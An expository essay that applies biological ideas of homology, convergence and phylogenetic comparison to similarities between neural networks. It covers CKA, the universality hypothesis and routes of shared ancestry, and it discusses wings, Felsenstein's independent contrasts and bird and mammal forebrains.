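# Homology, Convergence and Shared Ancestry in Comparisons of Neural Networks

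## Homology, analogy and what a network can inherit

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers until its outputs are right. Researchers often find the same features inside different networks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay on the inner workings of image classifiers, reported units that respond to curved lines in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. One possible explanation is that the task or the visible world requires any network that learns to classify photographs to detect curves.

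That conclusion requires the networks to be independent cases, as an example from plants shows. The review *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (Scossa, Bulut et al., 2026) reports that C4 photosynthesis, the variant that maize uses, has evolved independently at least 61 times. Those 61 origins are strong evidence that plants in the right conditions tend to evolve C4. A field of ten thousand maize plants adds nothing to the count, because every plant in it inherited the trait from the same ancestor. With networks, it is easy to mistake inherited copies of a trait for independent origins.

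Similarity alone does not show whether two traits are homologous or analogous, because either common descent or independent origin could explain it. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025) make this point about memory and decision-making in bacteria, slime moulds and animals in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*. They also follow the biologist Meyerowitz in explaining why cases of independent origin are so useful. Because plants and animals evolved multicellular development separately, comparing them can reveal what is general about development and what is peculiar to one group.

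### The biological terms

The biologists Minelli and Fusco credit the anatomist Richard Owen with the modern use of "homologue" and "analogue". In 1843 Owen defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function", and an analogue as a part that does the same job as a part of another animal. A human arm and a whale's flipper are homologous. They contain the same major bones, though people use their arms to throw and whales use their flippers to steer. A fly's wing and a bird's wing are analogous, since both are used for flight but develop from quite different structures.

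Owen considered two organs "the same" if they held the same place in an ideal body plan. In 1859, Charles Darwin's theory replaced that plan with a real ancestor. The arm and the flipper match because both descend from that ancestor's forelimb.

Zoologists kept using "homology" without saying which meaning they intended. This annoyed E. Ray Lankester enough that he proposed two new terms in his 1870 paper, *On the use of the term Homology in modern Zoology*. He called likeness that comes from a common ancestor "homogeny", and close likeness of form that does not "homoplasy". Only "homoplasy" stuck, and biologists today use "homology" for what Lankester called homogeny, which is similarity between traits because both descend from the same trait in a common ancestor.

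Lankester's best example is the heart. Birds and mammals both have four chambers, and anatomists of his day matched them one to one. But Lankester argued that the common ancestor of birds and mammals very probably had only three, with a single ventricle. The two ventricles of a bird, taken together, are therefore homologous with the two of a mammal, but a bird's right ventricle is not homologous with a mammal's right ventricle. The wall dividing the ventricles arose twice, under the same demand to supply a warm body with blood. A claim of homology therefore applies at a particular level of detail and can fail at a finer one.

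Lankester kept "analogy" as the broader term. Any two organs with the same function are analogous, whether or not they look alike, whereas homoplasy requires a close resemblance. In his example from outside biology, two peoples who have never met each devise a stone axe of similar form, and the likeness is homoplasy. Later versions of the axe among the first people all derive from one pattern, so they are homologous with each other but only homoplastic with the axes of the second people.

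Homoplasy now includes reversal, convergence and parallelism. Reversal is the return to an earlier state, as when snakes and legless lizards separately lost their limbs. In convergence, similar traits evolve separately. Marsupial moles, golden moles and northern moles belong to different lineages in different parts of the world, but all have cone-shaped heads and flat digging claws. In parallelism, similar traits evolve separately through the same inherited genes or developmental machinery. For example, the same change of one amino acid in a protein affects pigmentation in both beach mice and mammoths.

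Biologists have never agreed on where parallelism stops and convergence starts. According to Scossa and colleagues' history of the terms, they at first marked only whether the animals were close or distant relatives, and nobody could say at what distance two species become unrelated. David Jablonski proposed instead that two lineages evolve in parallel if they start from the same ancestral state. Stephen Jay Gould called it parallelism if the underlying machinery is homologous. The mice and the mammoths are a case of convergence if judged by how closely they are related, but of parallelism by Gould's test. Even Gould's test doesn't specify whether the match has to be in the mutation, the gene or the pathway, and Scossa and colleagues prefer to call the whole spectrum convergent evolution and then state the mechanism in each case. Gould's distinction is still the one worth applying to networks,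 because one can often find out whether two networks started with the same machinery.

Knowing that a feature arose separately also leaves its cause unknown. Scossa and colleagues list natural selection, constraints on what an organism can build, and random drift as possible causes, and warn that most cases probably involve a mix. Similarly, a feature that arose independently in many networks may reflect the task or the narrow range of things that current designs learn easily.

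### The parts of a network

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Training changes the weights but normally leaves the architecture, meaning the kinds of layers and the way they connect, as the designers specified it.

The values of a network's weights before training are called the initialization. A program usually draws them at random, starting from a number called the seed. Each seed gives a different set of values, which the program can reproduce from the same seed. Training then runs through the training data, a collection of examples such as photographs or text, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Before text reaches a language model, a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed list and replaces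 each piece with a number, so two models with different tokenizers can receive the same sentence in different pieces.

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most people fine-tune one instead. They take a base model, which someone else has trained on a large general dataset, and continue training it on a smaller dataset of their own. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights.

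A layer's representation of an input is the activity of its units when the network receives that input. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as the presence of a curve at a certain angle. Sometimes a single unit encodes a feature, but often a feature corresponds to a weighted combination of several units, called a direction. One unit can also respond to several different things. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in one classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Examining single units is therefore a limited way to identify features.

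### Four routes of shared ancestry

Species inherit traits through reproduction. Two networks can have a common source in at least four ways, which the table lists roughly from most to least direct.

| What the networks share | How it gets into both | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Developers copy a trained model and train the copies further | Two chat models fine-tuned from the base model Llama 2 |
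| Training data | Both learn from the same examples | The image classifiers AlexNet and VGG19, both trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs |
| Another model's outputs | A student learns to reproduce a teacher's answers | A small language model distilled from a large one |
| Design | Engineers reuse an architecture, a tokenizer or a training recipe | ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, image classifiers that differ mainly in their number of layers |

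The routes usually occur together. Two models fine-tuned from one base share its weights, the data behind those weights, its architecture and usually its tokenizer. Training the same architecture twice on the same data with different seeds removes the shared weights but keeps the shared data and design. That is a useful experiment, but "independently trained" in a paper often means only that the networks were trained separately from different seeds.

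Data also fits awkwardly on the list, because it could equally be called part of the environment in which both networks were trained. That would make it more like the warm body that shaped both hearts than like an ancestor. Whether number features shared by language models count as homologous or analogous depends on this choice.

Two networks with a common ancestor can share a trait that neither inherited from it, as in Lankester's example of the heart. Suppose two chat models descend from one base model and both decline to give medical advice. If the base model already declined, the trait is homologous. If two companies each added the refusals in their own fine-tuning, the trait is homoplastic, however closely related the models are.

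### Measuring similarity with CKA

One has to establish that two networks are similar before asking where the similarity came from. Comparing weights one by one cannot show this for networks with different seeds, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Unit 12 in one network may have the same function as unit 340 in another, or as a mixture of several units.

The usual remedy is to compare how the networks arrange the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centered kernel alignment, or CKA, for this purpose. Run the same *n* images through both networks. Write the activity of a layer in the first network as a table *X*, with one row per image and one column per unit, and do the same for the second network in *Y*. Subtract from each column its average. Linear CKA is then

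$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the double bars with an *F* mean: square every entry of the table, add them up and take the root. The top line multiplies every unit of one network with every unit of the other across the images, and grows when they vary together. The bottom line rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. There is an equivalent way to get the same number. For each network, make a table of how similar it makes every pair of images, then measure how well the two tables agree.

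In a toy case, two networks with one unit each are shown the same three images. If the first unit's activity is 1, 0, −1 and the second's is 2, 0, −2, the numerator is 4² = 16, the denominator is 2 × 8 = 16, and CKA is 1. If the second unit's activity is instead 1, −2, 1, the numerator is 0, so CKA is 0.

The score stays the same if one reorders the units, rotates the images together in the space of activity, or multiplies all activity by a constant. It changes if one stretches some directions more than others, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that any measure that ignores such stretching gives the same answer for every full-rank representation with at least as many units as images, so such a measure is useless for wide layers.

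Their test used ten networks with the same ten-layer architecture but different initializations, all trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They tested whether each measure could match a layer in one network to the corresponding layer in another. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best of several older methods based on canonical correlation. The gap was particular to that kind of network. On transformers, the architecture behind most language models, all the measures did reasonably well.

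A high CKA is weak evidence that two networks are broadly similar, because the formula gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most, and agreement on a few of these can produce a high score. In the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, the part that two networks shared spanned about ten dimensions, which matches the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Two classifiers that both separate those classes will agree on that much. CKA also can't show whether a similarity was inherited. A network and its exact copy score 1, but so would two unrelated networks that happened to arrange the images identically.

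### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is the claim that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features. Its best-known early statement is the third of three "speculative claims" in the 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Here, a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Biologists would call this a claim about convergence, and Olah and colleagues use "analogous" more loosely than Owen did.

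Olah and colleagues called their own evidence anecdotal. They found curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They also found a couple of these low-level features in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. The data therefore varied somewhat, but the architectures varied only within one family, convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Of the four routes above, these findings are some evidence against shared data and very little against shared design.

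They also noted that the activations of two units can be correlated without the units encoding the same feature. A fur detector and a dog-body detector, for example, would respond together on most photographs. A proper demonstration would identify several features, find those same features in many models, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. If universality holds in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on every model. If it mostly fails, researchers would have to pick a few important models, study each from scratch, and hope that the models stop changing every year.

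### Kist's mapping

Kist's opinion article *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026) tries to apply the biological terms directly to neural networks. Both of its peer reviewers approved it with reservations. Kist separates structural similarity, a property of the architecture before any training, from functional similarity, which concerns outputs and representations. Kist classes ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 as homologues because they share a blueprint, and convolutional networks and vision transformers as convergent because they do the same job with very different structures. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch draw on every other.

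Kist would go on to draw a phylogeny, a branching tree of descent, for architectures. One method that Kist and co-workers have tried is to write each network as a string of layer types and align two strings with an algorithm made for DNA and protein sequences, penalizing each gap or mismatch. As Kist says, this works poorly for networks with parallel branches or connections that skip layers, which include a great many modern ones.

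The scheme classifies by architecture, so it follows only one of the four routes. It counts two copies of ResNet-50 trained from different seeds on entirely different photographs as homologues, although nothing they learned has a common source except the design. It would count a vision transformer distilled from a convolutional network as convergent with its teacher. Kist mentions distillation and the transfer of weights between similar networks, but as tasks a similarity measure might help with rather than as lines of descent. The article also gives a good argument against reading too much into structure, because the same small network can compute AND, OR or XOR, depending only on its weights.

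A more basic problem with the tree is that it groups networks by structural similarity and then treats the groups as families, which is the step that Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims warn against. Kist calls the analogies "conceptual rather than literal" and says that networks do not evolve by inheritance as species do. That is fair for architectures, since engineers copy ideas from anywhere, but not for fine-tuned models, because their developers literally copied the parent's weights.

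## Wings: how biologists test for common ancestry

Birds, bats and insects all have wings, but wings evolved separately in each group, from ancestors that could not fly. Sorting animals by structural similarity, as Kist sorts architectures, might wrongly put all three in one family. Bird and bat wings are both forelimbs, however, and both groups inherited their forelimbs from their last common ancestor.

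Whether the two wings are homologous therefore depends on the level of comparison, as it did with Lankester's hearts. McCune and Schimenti (2012), in *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits*, argue that a rigorous claim of homology names both the trait and the group of species it applies to. Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs of tetrapods, the vertebrates with four limbs. As wings, they are convergent and not homologous at any level. The wings of a dragonfly and a bee, by contrast, are homologous as wings, because all winged insects inherited their wings from one ancestor.

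The ancestors are long dead and most left no fossils, so biologists have to use living animals and the available fossils to work out which similarities came from a common ancestor.

### Remane's criteria

In 1952 the German zoologist Adolf Remane set out three main criteria for recognizing homologous structures. Two structures may be homologous if they have the same position in the body, match in their detailed structure, or are connected by a series of intermediate forms. These are rules of thumb, and a claim of homology is stronger when it meets more of them.

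The first test is position. A bird's wing and a bat's wing both join the body at the shoulder, where a mouse has its front legs. An insect's wings join the upper side of the thorax, the middle section of the body, with a full set of six legs below them.

The wings of birds and bats again match as forelimbs in their detailed structure. One bone runs from shoulder to elbow and two run from elbow to wrist, followed by small wrist bones and then fingers. Mice and crocodiles have the same arrangement. Flight doesn't require it, so inheritance is the more likely explanation. However, the parts that turn these limbs into wings don't match. A bat flies with skin stretched across four very long fingers, while a bird flies with feathers and has only a few short fingers. An insect's wing has no bones and is a thin sheet of cuticle, the material of its outer shell, stiffened by veins.

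Fossil dinosaurs with feathered arms and grasping hands are intermediates between an ordinary reptile forelimb and a bird's wing. Nobody has found a comparable series for bats, whose oldest known skeletons already have wings. Even so, any series connecting a bird's wing to a bat's would have to pass through forelimbs that were not wings. This is evidence that the two are homologous as forelimbs but not as wings.

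Intermediates matter most when homologous parts no longer match in position and structure. *A Logical Model of Homology for Comparative Biology* (Mabee, Balhoff and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the stapes, a tiny bone in the mammalian ear that is the undisputed homologue of the hyomandibula, a bone in the jaws of fishes. A zoologist comparing only a trout and a mouse would have little reason to match the two bones.

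The criteria can also conflict, as they do for the bird's wing. Many biologists match the wing's first digit with the first digit of other vertebrates based on fossils. But as Mabee and colleagues point out, developmental evidence usually leads to the opposite conclusion, because in the embryo the digit forms where a five-fingered animal would grow its second finger. Remane's criteria don't specify which kind of evidence should take priority, and biologists have had the same problem with regions of the bird and mammal forebrain.

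### Patterson's three tests

In 1982 the palaeontologist Colin Patterson proposed three tests that a claim of homology could fail: similarity, conjunction and congruence.

The similarity test is much the same as Remane's criteria. Two structures pass if they agree in position, detailed structure or development. Passing is a reason to propose that the structures are homologous, but it is not enough to show that they are.

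Under the conjunction test, two structures are not homologous if one animal has both of them. Patterson's example was an angel. Finding an animal with both arms and feathered wings would show that human arms and bird wings are not homologous. No one has found such an animal, and no bird or bat has front legs in addition to its wings, so the claim that their wings are forelimbs passes the test. A bee has legs and wings on the same body segments, so its wings cannot be homologous to another insect's legs.

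The test needs an exception for parts that repeat within one body, such as vertebrae. Mabee and colleagues call the relation between such parts serial homology and distinguish it from homology between species. A bee's front and hind wings can be serially homologous even though every bee has both.

Passing the conjunction test is weak evidence. No animal has both a bee's wing and a bat's wing, so that comparison passes as well.

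Congruence is the most demanding of the three tests. If a trait is homologous in several species, it should mark out the same groups of species that other homologous traits do. As McCune and Schimenti explain, Patterson equated homology with what biologists call a synapomorphy, a new trait that a group shares because its common ancestor acquired it. Vertebrae, for example, mark out the vertebrates. If birds and bats had inherited their wings from one winged ancestor, other traits should mark out the same group as wings do. But other traits group bats with mice, which also have hair, feed their young on milk and have three small bones in each middle ear, none of which is true of birds.

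| Comparison | Similarity | Conjunction | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and bat, as forelimbs | pass | pass | pass |
| Bird and bat, as wings | fail | pass | fail |
| Bird and bee, as wings | fail | pass | fail |
| Dragonfly and bee, as wings | pass | pass | pass |

### Counting steps on a tree

Biologists can put numbers on congruence by counting evolutionary changes on a phylogeny. Take five animals whose relationships are well established:

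(frog, ((crocodile, bird), (mouse, bat)))

Each pair of brackets encloses animals that are more closely related to each other than to any animal outside them. Among these animals, the crocodile is the bird's closest relative, the mouse is the bat's, and the frog is the most distant from the rest. Only the bird and the bat have wings.

If wings appeared once on the line leading to birds and once on the line leading to bats, that history takes two steps. If they appeared only once, in the common ancestor of the crocodile, bird, mouse and bat, then the crocodile's line and the mouse's line must each have lost them. That history takes three steps, one gain and two losses. Under the rule of parsimony, biologists prefer the history with the fewest steps, which here is the one where wings arose twice.

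With more species, there are too many histories to list. In 1971 the biologist Walter Fitch published a method that finds the smallest number of steps without going through every history. It works from the tips of the tree towards the root. At each fork, it keeps whatever states the two branches have in common. If they have none in common, it keeps both states and counts one step. The crocodile is wingless and the bird is winged, so their fork gets both states and counts as one step. The mouse and the bat add another in the same way. The fork that joins the two pairs adds no step, because both sides allow either state. The frog is wingless, so the root is wingless too. The total is two steps, the fewest possible on this tree.

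The consistency index compares this total with the best possible case:

$$\mathrm{CI}=\frac{m}{s}$$

Here *m* is the smallest number of steps the trait could take on any tree, and *s* is the smallest number it could take on this one. A trait with two states needs at least one step when species differ in it, so *m* is 1. On this tree *s* is 2, so the consistency index of wings is 1/2. An index of 1 means that the trait fits the tree without homoplasy. Forelimbs would have an index of 1 if the tree also included a trout, which has fins, as a more distant relative of all five animals. A single origin after the trout's line split off would then explain the whole pattern.

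Wings would get a perfect score on a tree that made the bird and the bat each other's closest relatives, since wings would then need only one step. But hair, milk and the three ear bones would each need two steps instead of one, because the mouse and the bat have them and the bird doesn't. Across all four traits, the tree that pairs bird with bat takes seven steps and the usual tree takes five. Wings fail the congruence test because the tree that saves one step on wings adds three steps elsewhere.

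### When parsimony misleads

Counting steps this way treats gains and losses as equally likely, which they often aren't. Suppose we give each gain a weight *g* and each loss a weight *l*, with larger weights for less likely changes. Two gains then have a total weight of 2*g*, while one gain and two losses have a total of *g* + 2*l*. If *g* is more than twice *l*, a single origin explains the same five animals with the lower total.

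A lineage can lose a gene far more easily than it can evolve the same one again. *Conservation and co-option in developmental programmes* (Sanetra, Begemann and colleagues, 2005) describes a steroid receptor gene in the sea slug *Aplysia* whose sequence most resembles that of the human estrogen receptor. Fruit flies and the nematode worm *C. elegans* have no such gene, and biologists had thought it first evolved in vertebrates. Two lineages are very unlikely to evolve such similar sequences separately. If they instead inherited the gene from a common ancestor, several other lineages must have lost it. This is plausible, since the worm has lost about 31% of its ancestral gene families and the fly about 26%.

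The choice of species also matters. Without the frog, a winged ancestor with two losses would take two steps, the same as a wingless ancestor with two gains, and the remaining four animals couldn't show which ancestor they had. Adding a lizard and a horse to the original five strengthens the case for two origins. Both are wingless and branch off within the tree, so a single origin now requires four losses and takes five steps in total, while two origins still take two. The conclusion about wings is secure because birds and bats have a great many wingless relatives.

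Rapid evolution causes a different problem. DNA has only four letters, so two lineages that change quickly will often arrive at the same letter by chance. Parsimony treats such matches as inherited and can wrongly group the two lineages, an error called long-branch attraction. Collecting more DNA from the same species can make it worse, because chance matches accumulate along with the real ones. This is one reason biologists now often use statistical models that account for repeated changes on a long branch.

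These tests also depend on having the right tree. Mabee and colleagues note that when biologists revise a phylogeny, the homology claims they tested on it also come into question.

### Deep homology in flies and chicks

The wings of birds and insects failed the tests of similarity and congruence, but geneticists found that some of the same genes help to build both. In *Fossils, Genes and the Evolution of Animal Limbs*, Shubin, Tabin and Carroll compared the bud that becomes a chick's wing with the disc of cells in a fly larva that becomes a fly's wing. Cells at the rear of the chick's wing bud produce a signal called Sonic hedgehog, and cells at the rear of the fly's disc produce one called hedgehog. The genes for the two signals are homologous. In both animals, whose lineages separated more than 500 million years ago, this signal switches on further signals that lay out the pattern of the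 appendage.

Biologists call this deep homology, meaning that inherited genes or gene networks underlie structures that arose separately. The hedgehog genes of the chick and the fly are homologous, although their wings are not. Shubin, Tabin and Carroll returned to the idea in *Deep homology and the origins of evolutionary novelty* (2009), applying it to animal eyes, tetrapod limbs and the giant horns of some beetles. They argued that each of these structures arose through changes to genetic circuits that early animals already had.

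Shared genes are not enough to conclude that the wings of flies and chicks are modified versions of limbs in their common ancestor. Held, in *Deep Homology*, accepts that appendages in different animals use a common set of genes to mark out their axes, but does not find the case for an ancestor with appendages compelling. The gene *Distal-less* shows why the inference is risky. It is active in the limbs of vertebrates and in the tube feet of sea urchins and starfish, but Sanetra and colleagues found little in common among its functions across animals beyond a general role in regulating how cells multiply. They suggest that the ancestor probably had no legs, and perhaps only some small outgrowths of the body wall. McCune and Schimenti add that *Distal-less* is also involved in the eyespots on a butterfly's wing, which are flat patches of colour, not appendages. An old gene seems to have acquired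 new uses in different lineages, which biologists call co-option.

A trait can also be homologous even when the genetics behind it differ. Sanetra and colleagues say it is reasonable to assume that the wingless castes of ants have a single origin, yet closely related ant species interrupt wing development by different mechanisms. Shared genes are therefore neither necessary for homology nor enough to establish it.

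Comparing more genes helps only to a limited extent. Sanetra and colleagues discuss a case in which researchers compared the expression of 22 genes in the developing nervous systems of several animal groups, found a similar pattern for at least 14 of the genes and proposed a homology. Sanetra and colleagues object that there is no obvious threshold for how many genes must match, and wonder whether 10 out of 22 would still have been enough.

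The biologist Günter Wagner has proposed looking for a core network of genes that gives a structure its identity. McCune and Schimenti accept this only if the network is conserved across the same group of species as the structure and experiments show that it is responsible for the structure's identity. They also warn that signalling pathways with many unrelated uses are poor evidence that one structure is a modified version of another. Hedgehog is one such pathway. Its presence in two kinds of wing is good evidence that the signal was inherited, but weak evidence that the wings themselves had a common origin.

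### Parallelism or convergence

Biologists already disagreed about the distinction between parallel and convergent traits, and deep homology makes it harder to draw. By Jablonski's test, the wings of birds and bats are parallel because both started from the same ancestral state, a forelimb that was not a wing. The wings of birds and insects are convergent because they started from different states. Gould's test gives no clear answer, because the result depends on what counts as the underlying machinery. Even the wings of a bird and a fly could be called parallel if hedgehog counts, but they would be convergent if the machinery had to be specific to wings.

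Patterson's tests define the terms in another way. He used "parallelism" for traits that pass the similarity test but fail congruence, and "convergence" for traits that fail both. Bird wings are made of feathers and bat wings of skin, so by his definitions they are convergent, the opposite of Jablonski's answer. The terms are confusing enough that the glossary in Scossa and colleagues' review swaps their original meanings, contradicting the review's main text.

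The terminology reflects a disagreement about what causes similarity that was not inherited. Scossa and colleagues describe one camp, the "externalists", who consider natural selection the only cause. Their opponents, mostly developmental biologists, think internal constraints also play a part. Two lineages that use the same inherited machinery may reach the same result because that machinery produces it easily. This explanation is much weaker when the lineages use quite different machinery, and the demands of the environment become a more likely cause.

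The strongest reason to drop the distinction is that the genetics don't follow the family tree neatly. Populations of a single species sometimes acquire the same trait through different genes, while distant species, such as beach mice and mammoths, sometimes acquire it through the same mutation. Two mutations in one gene can even produce the same trait by different mechanisms. But some cases fit the traditional picture well, such as changes of flower colour in morning glories and monkeyflowers, where the same genes recur among close relatives.

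Scossa and colleagues prefer to describe a spectrum. At one end, lineages reach a similar trait through different pathways and genes. At the other, they acquire identical mutations at the same position in the same ancestral gene. A spectrum fits the evidence better than two separate categories. The mechanism still matters, because a trait that evolved twice through different genes is better evidence of what the environment selects for than one that evolved twice through the same gene.

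### Galton's problem

There are about 11,000 living species of birds and more than 1,400 species of bats, and nearly all of them can fly. Flight evolved once in the lineage of birds and once in the lineage of bats, so someone who wants to know what kind of body flight requires has two independent cases to study rather than more than 12,000.

Anthropologists ran into the same difficulty with human societies. In an 1889 paper, Edward Tylor compared marriage and descent customs among more than 300 peoples and reported that certain customs tended to occur together. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of these peoples might have copied their customs from one another or inherited them from a common source, so nobody knew how many independent cases Tylor had. This is now called Galton's problem, and it also affects anyone who counts language models as independent cases, because many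 of them descend from a few base models.

In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) made the same objection to much of the statistics in evolutionary biology. Biologists often looked for a correlation between two traits by plotting one point for each species. The standard tests assume that each point is an independent draw from the same distribution, but species on a branching tree are not independent. Ignoring this makes correlations appear more significant than they are.

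### Independent contrasts

Felsenstein's solution was to analyse the differences between related species instead of the species themselves. Two sister species inherited the same starting point from their common ancestor, so any difference between them must have arisen after they split. A difference between another pair of sister species elsewhere on the tree arose separately, so these differences can serve as independent data points even though the species can't.

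The method assumes that traits evolve by Brownian motion, a random walk in which the expected variance of the change grows in proportion to time. Species that separated long ago should therefore differ more, and one has to correct for that before comparing their differences with others. For two species *i* and *j* with trait values *x* and branch lengths *v*, the standardized contrast is

$$c_{ij}=\frac{x_i-x_j}{\sqrt{v_i+v_j}}$$

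As LibreTexts' *Estimating Rates using Independent Contrasts* explains, the contrasts summarize how much a trait changed across each fork in the tree. After calculating one, replace the two species with an estimate of their common ancestor. If their branches are equally long, this is simply the average of the two. If not, the species on the shorter branch gets more weight. The estimate is uncertain, so lengthen the branch below the ancestor by

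$$\frac{v_iv_j}{v_i+v_j}$$

Then repeat the procedure until only the root is left. A tree of four species has three forks, so it provides three contrasts.

Suppose someone thinks long fingers help animals fly in the dark, and compares four species using these invented numbers. In two bird species, the longest finger is 2% and 6% of the wingspan, and the birds do 20% and 12% of their flying at night. In two bat species, the figures are 18% and 22% for finger length, and 84% and 76% for night flying. Across the four species, the correlation between finger length and night flying is 0.93, which looks like strong support for the idea.

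The next step is to add the tree, with branches measured in units of ten million years. We assume that the two birds separated 20 million years ago, as did the two bats, so each of the four species has a branch of length 2. The branches from the common ancestor of all four to the ancestor of the birds and to the ancestor of the bats each have length 31. This puts the deepest split 330 million years ago, roughly when the lineages of birds and mammals actually separated. The correction for uncertainty adds 1 to each of the long branches, making them 32.

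| Fork | Difference in finger length | Difference in night flying | Divide both by | Contrasts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two birds | 4 | −8 | √(2 + 2) = 2 | 2 and −4 | −8 |
| The two bats | 4 | −8 | √(2 + 2) = 2 | 2 and −4 | −8 |
| Bird ancestor and bat ancestor | 16 | 64 | √(32 + 32) = 8 | 2 and 8 | 16 |

The correlation between the contrasts is

$$r=\frac{\sum c_xc_y}{\sqrt{\sum c_x^2\,\sum c_y^2}}$$

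where *x* is finger length and *y* is night flying. The formula does not subtract an average first, because the direction of each subtraction is arbitrary. Taking bird from bat or bat from bird changes the sign of both contrasts and leaves their product the same. Here the three products add up to zero, so the correlation is exactly zero.

The original correlation between finger length and night flight came almost entirely from the old split between the bat and bird lineages. Bats have long fingers and fly at night, while birds have short fingers and mostly fly by day, so plotting two species of each made one difference look like several. Within each group, the species with longer fingers flies less at night.

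However, the correlation depends on the branch lengths. If the long branches had length 7 instead of 31, the deepest contrasts would be 4 and 16 instead of 2 and 8, and the correlation would be 0.58. Felsenstein's method counts the split between birds and bats as a single observation, but that observation can still dominate the result if the difference is large enough relative to its branch length. The method can also give wrong results if evolution doesn't resemble Brownian motion. For instance, if selection keeps pulling a trait back towards the same value, old splits produce smaller differences than the formula predicts.

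No correction can make one evolutionary event count as two. Bats differ from birds in hundreds of ways besides their fingers, and any of these might explain why bats fly at night. Properly testing whether long fingers explain it would require more lineages that evolved them separately. Pterosaurs, extinct reptiles whose wings were supported by one very long finger, would add a third lineage to the comparison.

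## Bird and mammal forebrains: a disputed neural homology

Biologists could work out the history of wings because birds and bats have many wingless relatives. They agree just as much on how birds and mammals are related, but have argued for decades over whether the two groups inherited their most advanced brain circuits from a common ancestor.

Some birds rival monkeys and apes in intelligence. Mammals owe much of their intelligence to the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Birds have no such sheet, and their pallium consists mostly of clumps of neurons. But the connections between these clumps resemble those between the layers of the neocortex.

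Anatomists divide most of the bird's pallium into four regions. The hyperpallium lies above the mesopallium, nidopallium and arcopallium, which together make up the dorsal ventricular ridge, or DVR. Reptiles also have a DVR, along with a small layered cortex. The last common ancestor of mammals, birds and reptiles, together called amniotes, lived about 320 million years ago. Fossil skulls preserve at most the outline of a brain, not its wiring.

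### The circuit

In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) describe a sensory circuit with three kinds of neuron. Input neurons receive signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and pass them to integrator neurons. The integrator neurons pass them to output neurons, which have long fibres leading out of the pallium. Mammals have this circuit in the neocortex, and birds have two such circuits.

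| Station | Mammalian neocortex | Bird DVR | Bird hyperpallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Layer 4 | Entopallium, an area within the nidopallium | Intercalated column |
| Integration | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium | Intermediate and densocellular columns |
| Output | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium | Apical column |

The table simplifies the anatomy. The mesopallium also acts as an integrator in the DVR circuit, and some neurons in the deep layers of the neocortex (5 and 6) are integrators too.

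Each of the two bird circuits could correspond to a different part of the neocortex, since mammals also have two visual pathways that reach different areas of it. Patterson's conjunction test therefore does not necessarily rule out one of the circuits, even though a single animal has both.

### The case for each position

The neuroanatomist Harvey Karten argued that the common ancestor already had the circuit and its cell types, and that mammals later arranged the cells in layers. His case rests on detailed similarities. Neurons at corresponding points in the circuit share electrical properties and several transcription factors (proteins that switch other genes on or off). *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* gives the example of neurons in an auditory area of zebra finches, which receive signals from the thalamus and express the gene *Rorβ*, as layer 4 neurons do in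 mammals. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* (Suzuki and Hirata, 2014) describes chicken neurons that express counterparts of other layer-specific genes. *Avian pallial circuits and cognition* (Güntürkün, 2021) adds that connections in both the DVR and the hyperpallium run at right angles to one another, as they do in the neocortex.

Embryologists such as Luis Puelles match brain regions by where they form in the embryo. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* uses the name "tetrapartite" for a model in which the pallium of every vertebrate has medial, dorsal, lateral and ventral divisions. The dorsal division produces the neocortex in mammals and the hyperpallium in birds. The lateral division produces the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex,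 in mammals and the mesopallium, which is part of the DVR, in birds. The ventral division produces the rest of the DVR. In mammals, it mostly produces the piriform cortex, which is involved in smell, and much of the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. On this view, the DVR corresponds to the claustrum and amygdala, even though its wiring resembles that of the neocortex.

The best argument for this view is that the divisions seem to be very old, because similar transcription factors mark them in distantly related vertebrates. Single-cell data also give some support. *Molecular and cellular evolution of the amygdala across species* reports that the rear of the chicken's DVR and the mammalian amygdala have broadly the same classes of cells, although the finer cell types tended to group by species. Researchers still disagree about how many divisions there are.

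If the DVR and the neocortex come from different divisions, the simplest explanation for their similar circuits is convergence. Separate stations for input, integration and output may just be an efficient way to process what an animal sees and hears, in which case natural selection could have produced them more than once. Convergence would also explain why nobody has described such a circuit in amphibians, and why later research failed to confirm a report of one in fish.

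### Four kinds of evidence

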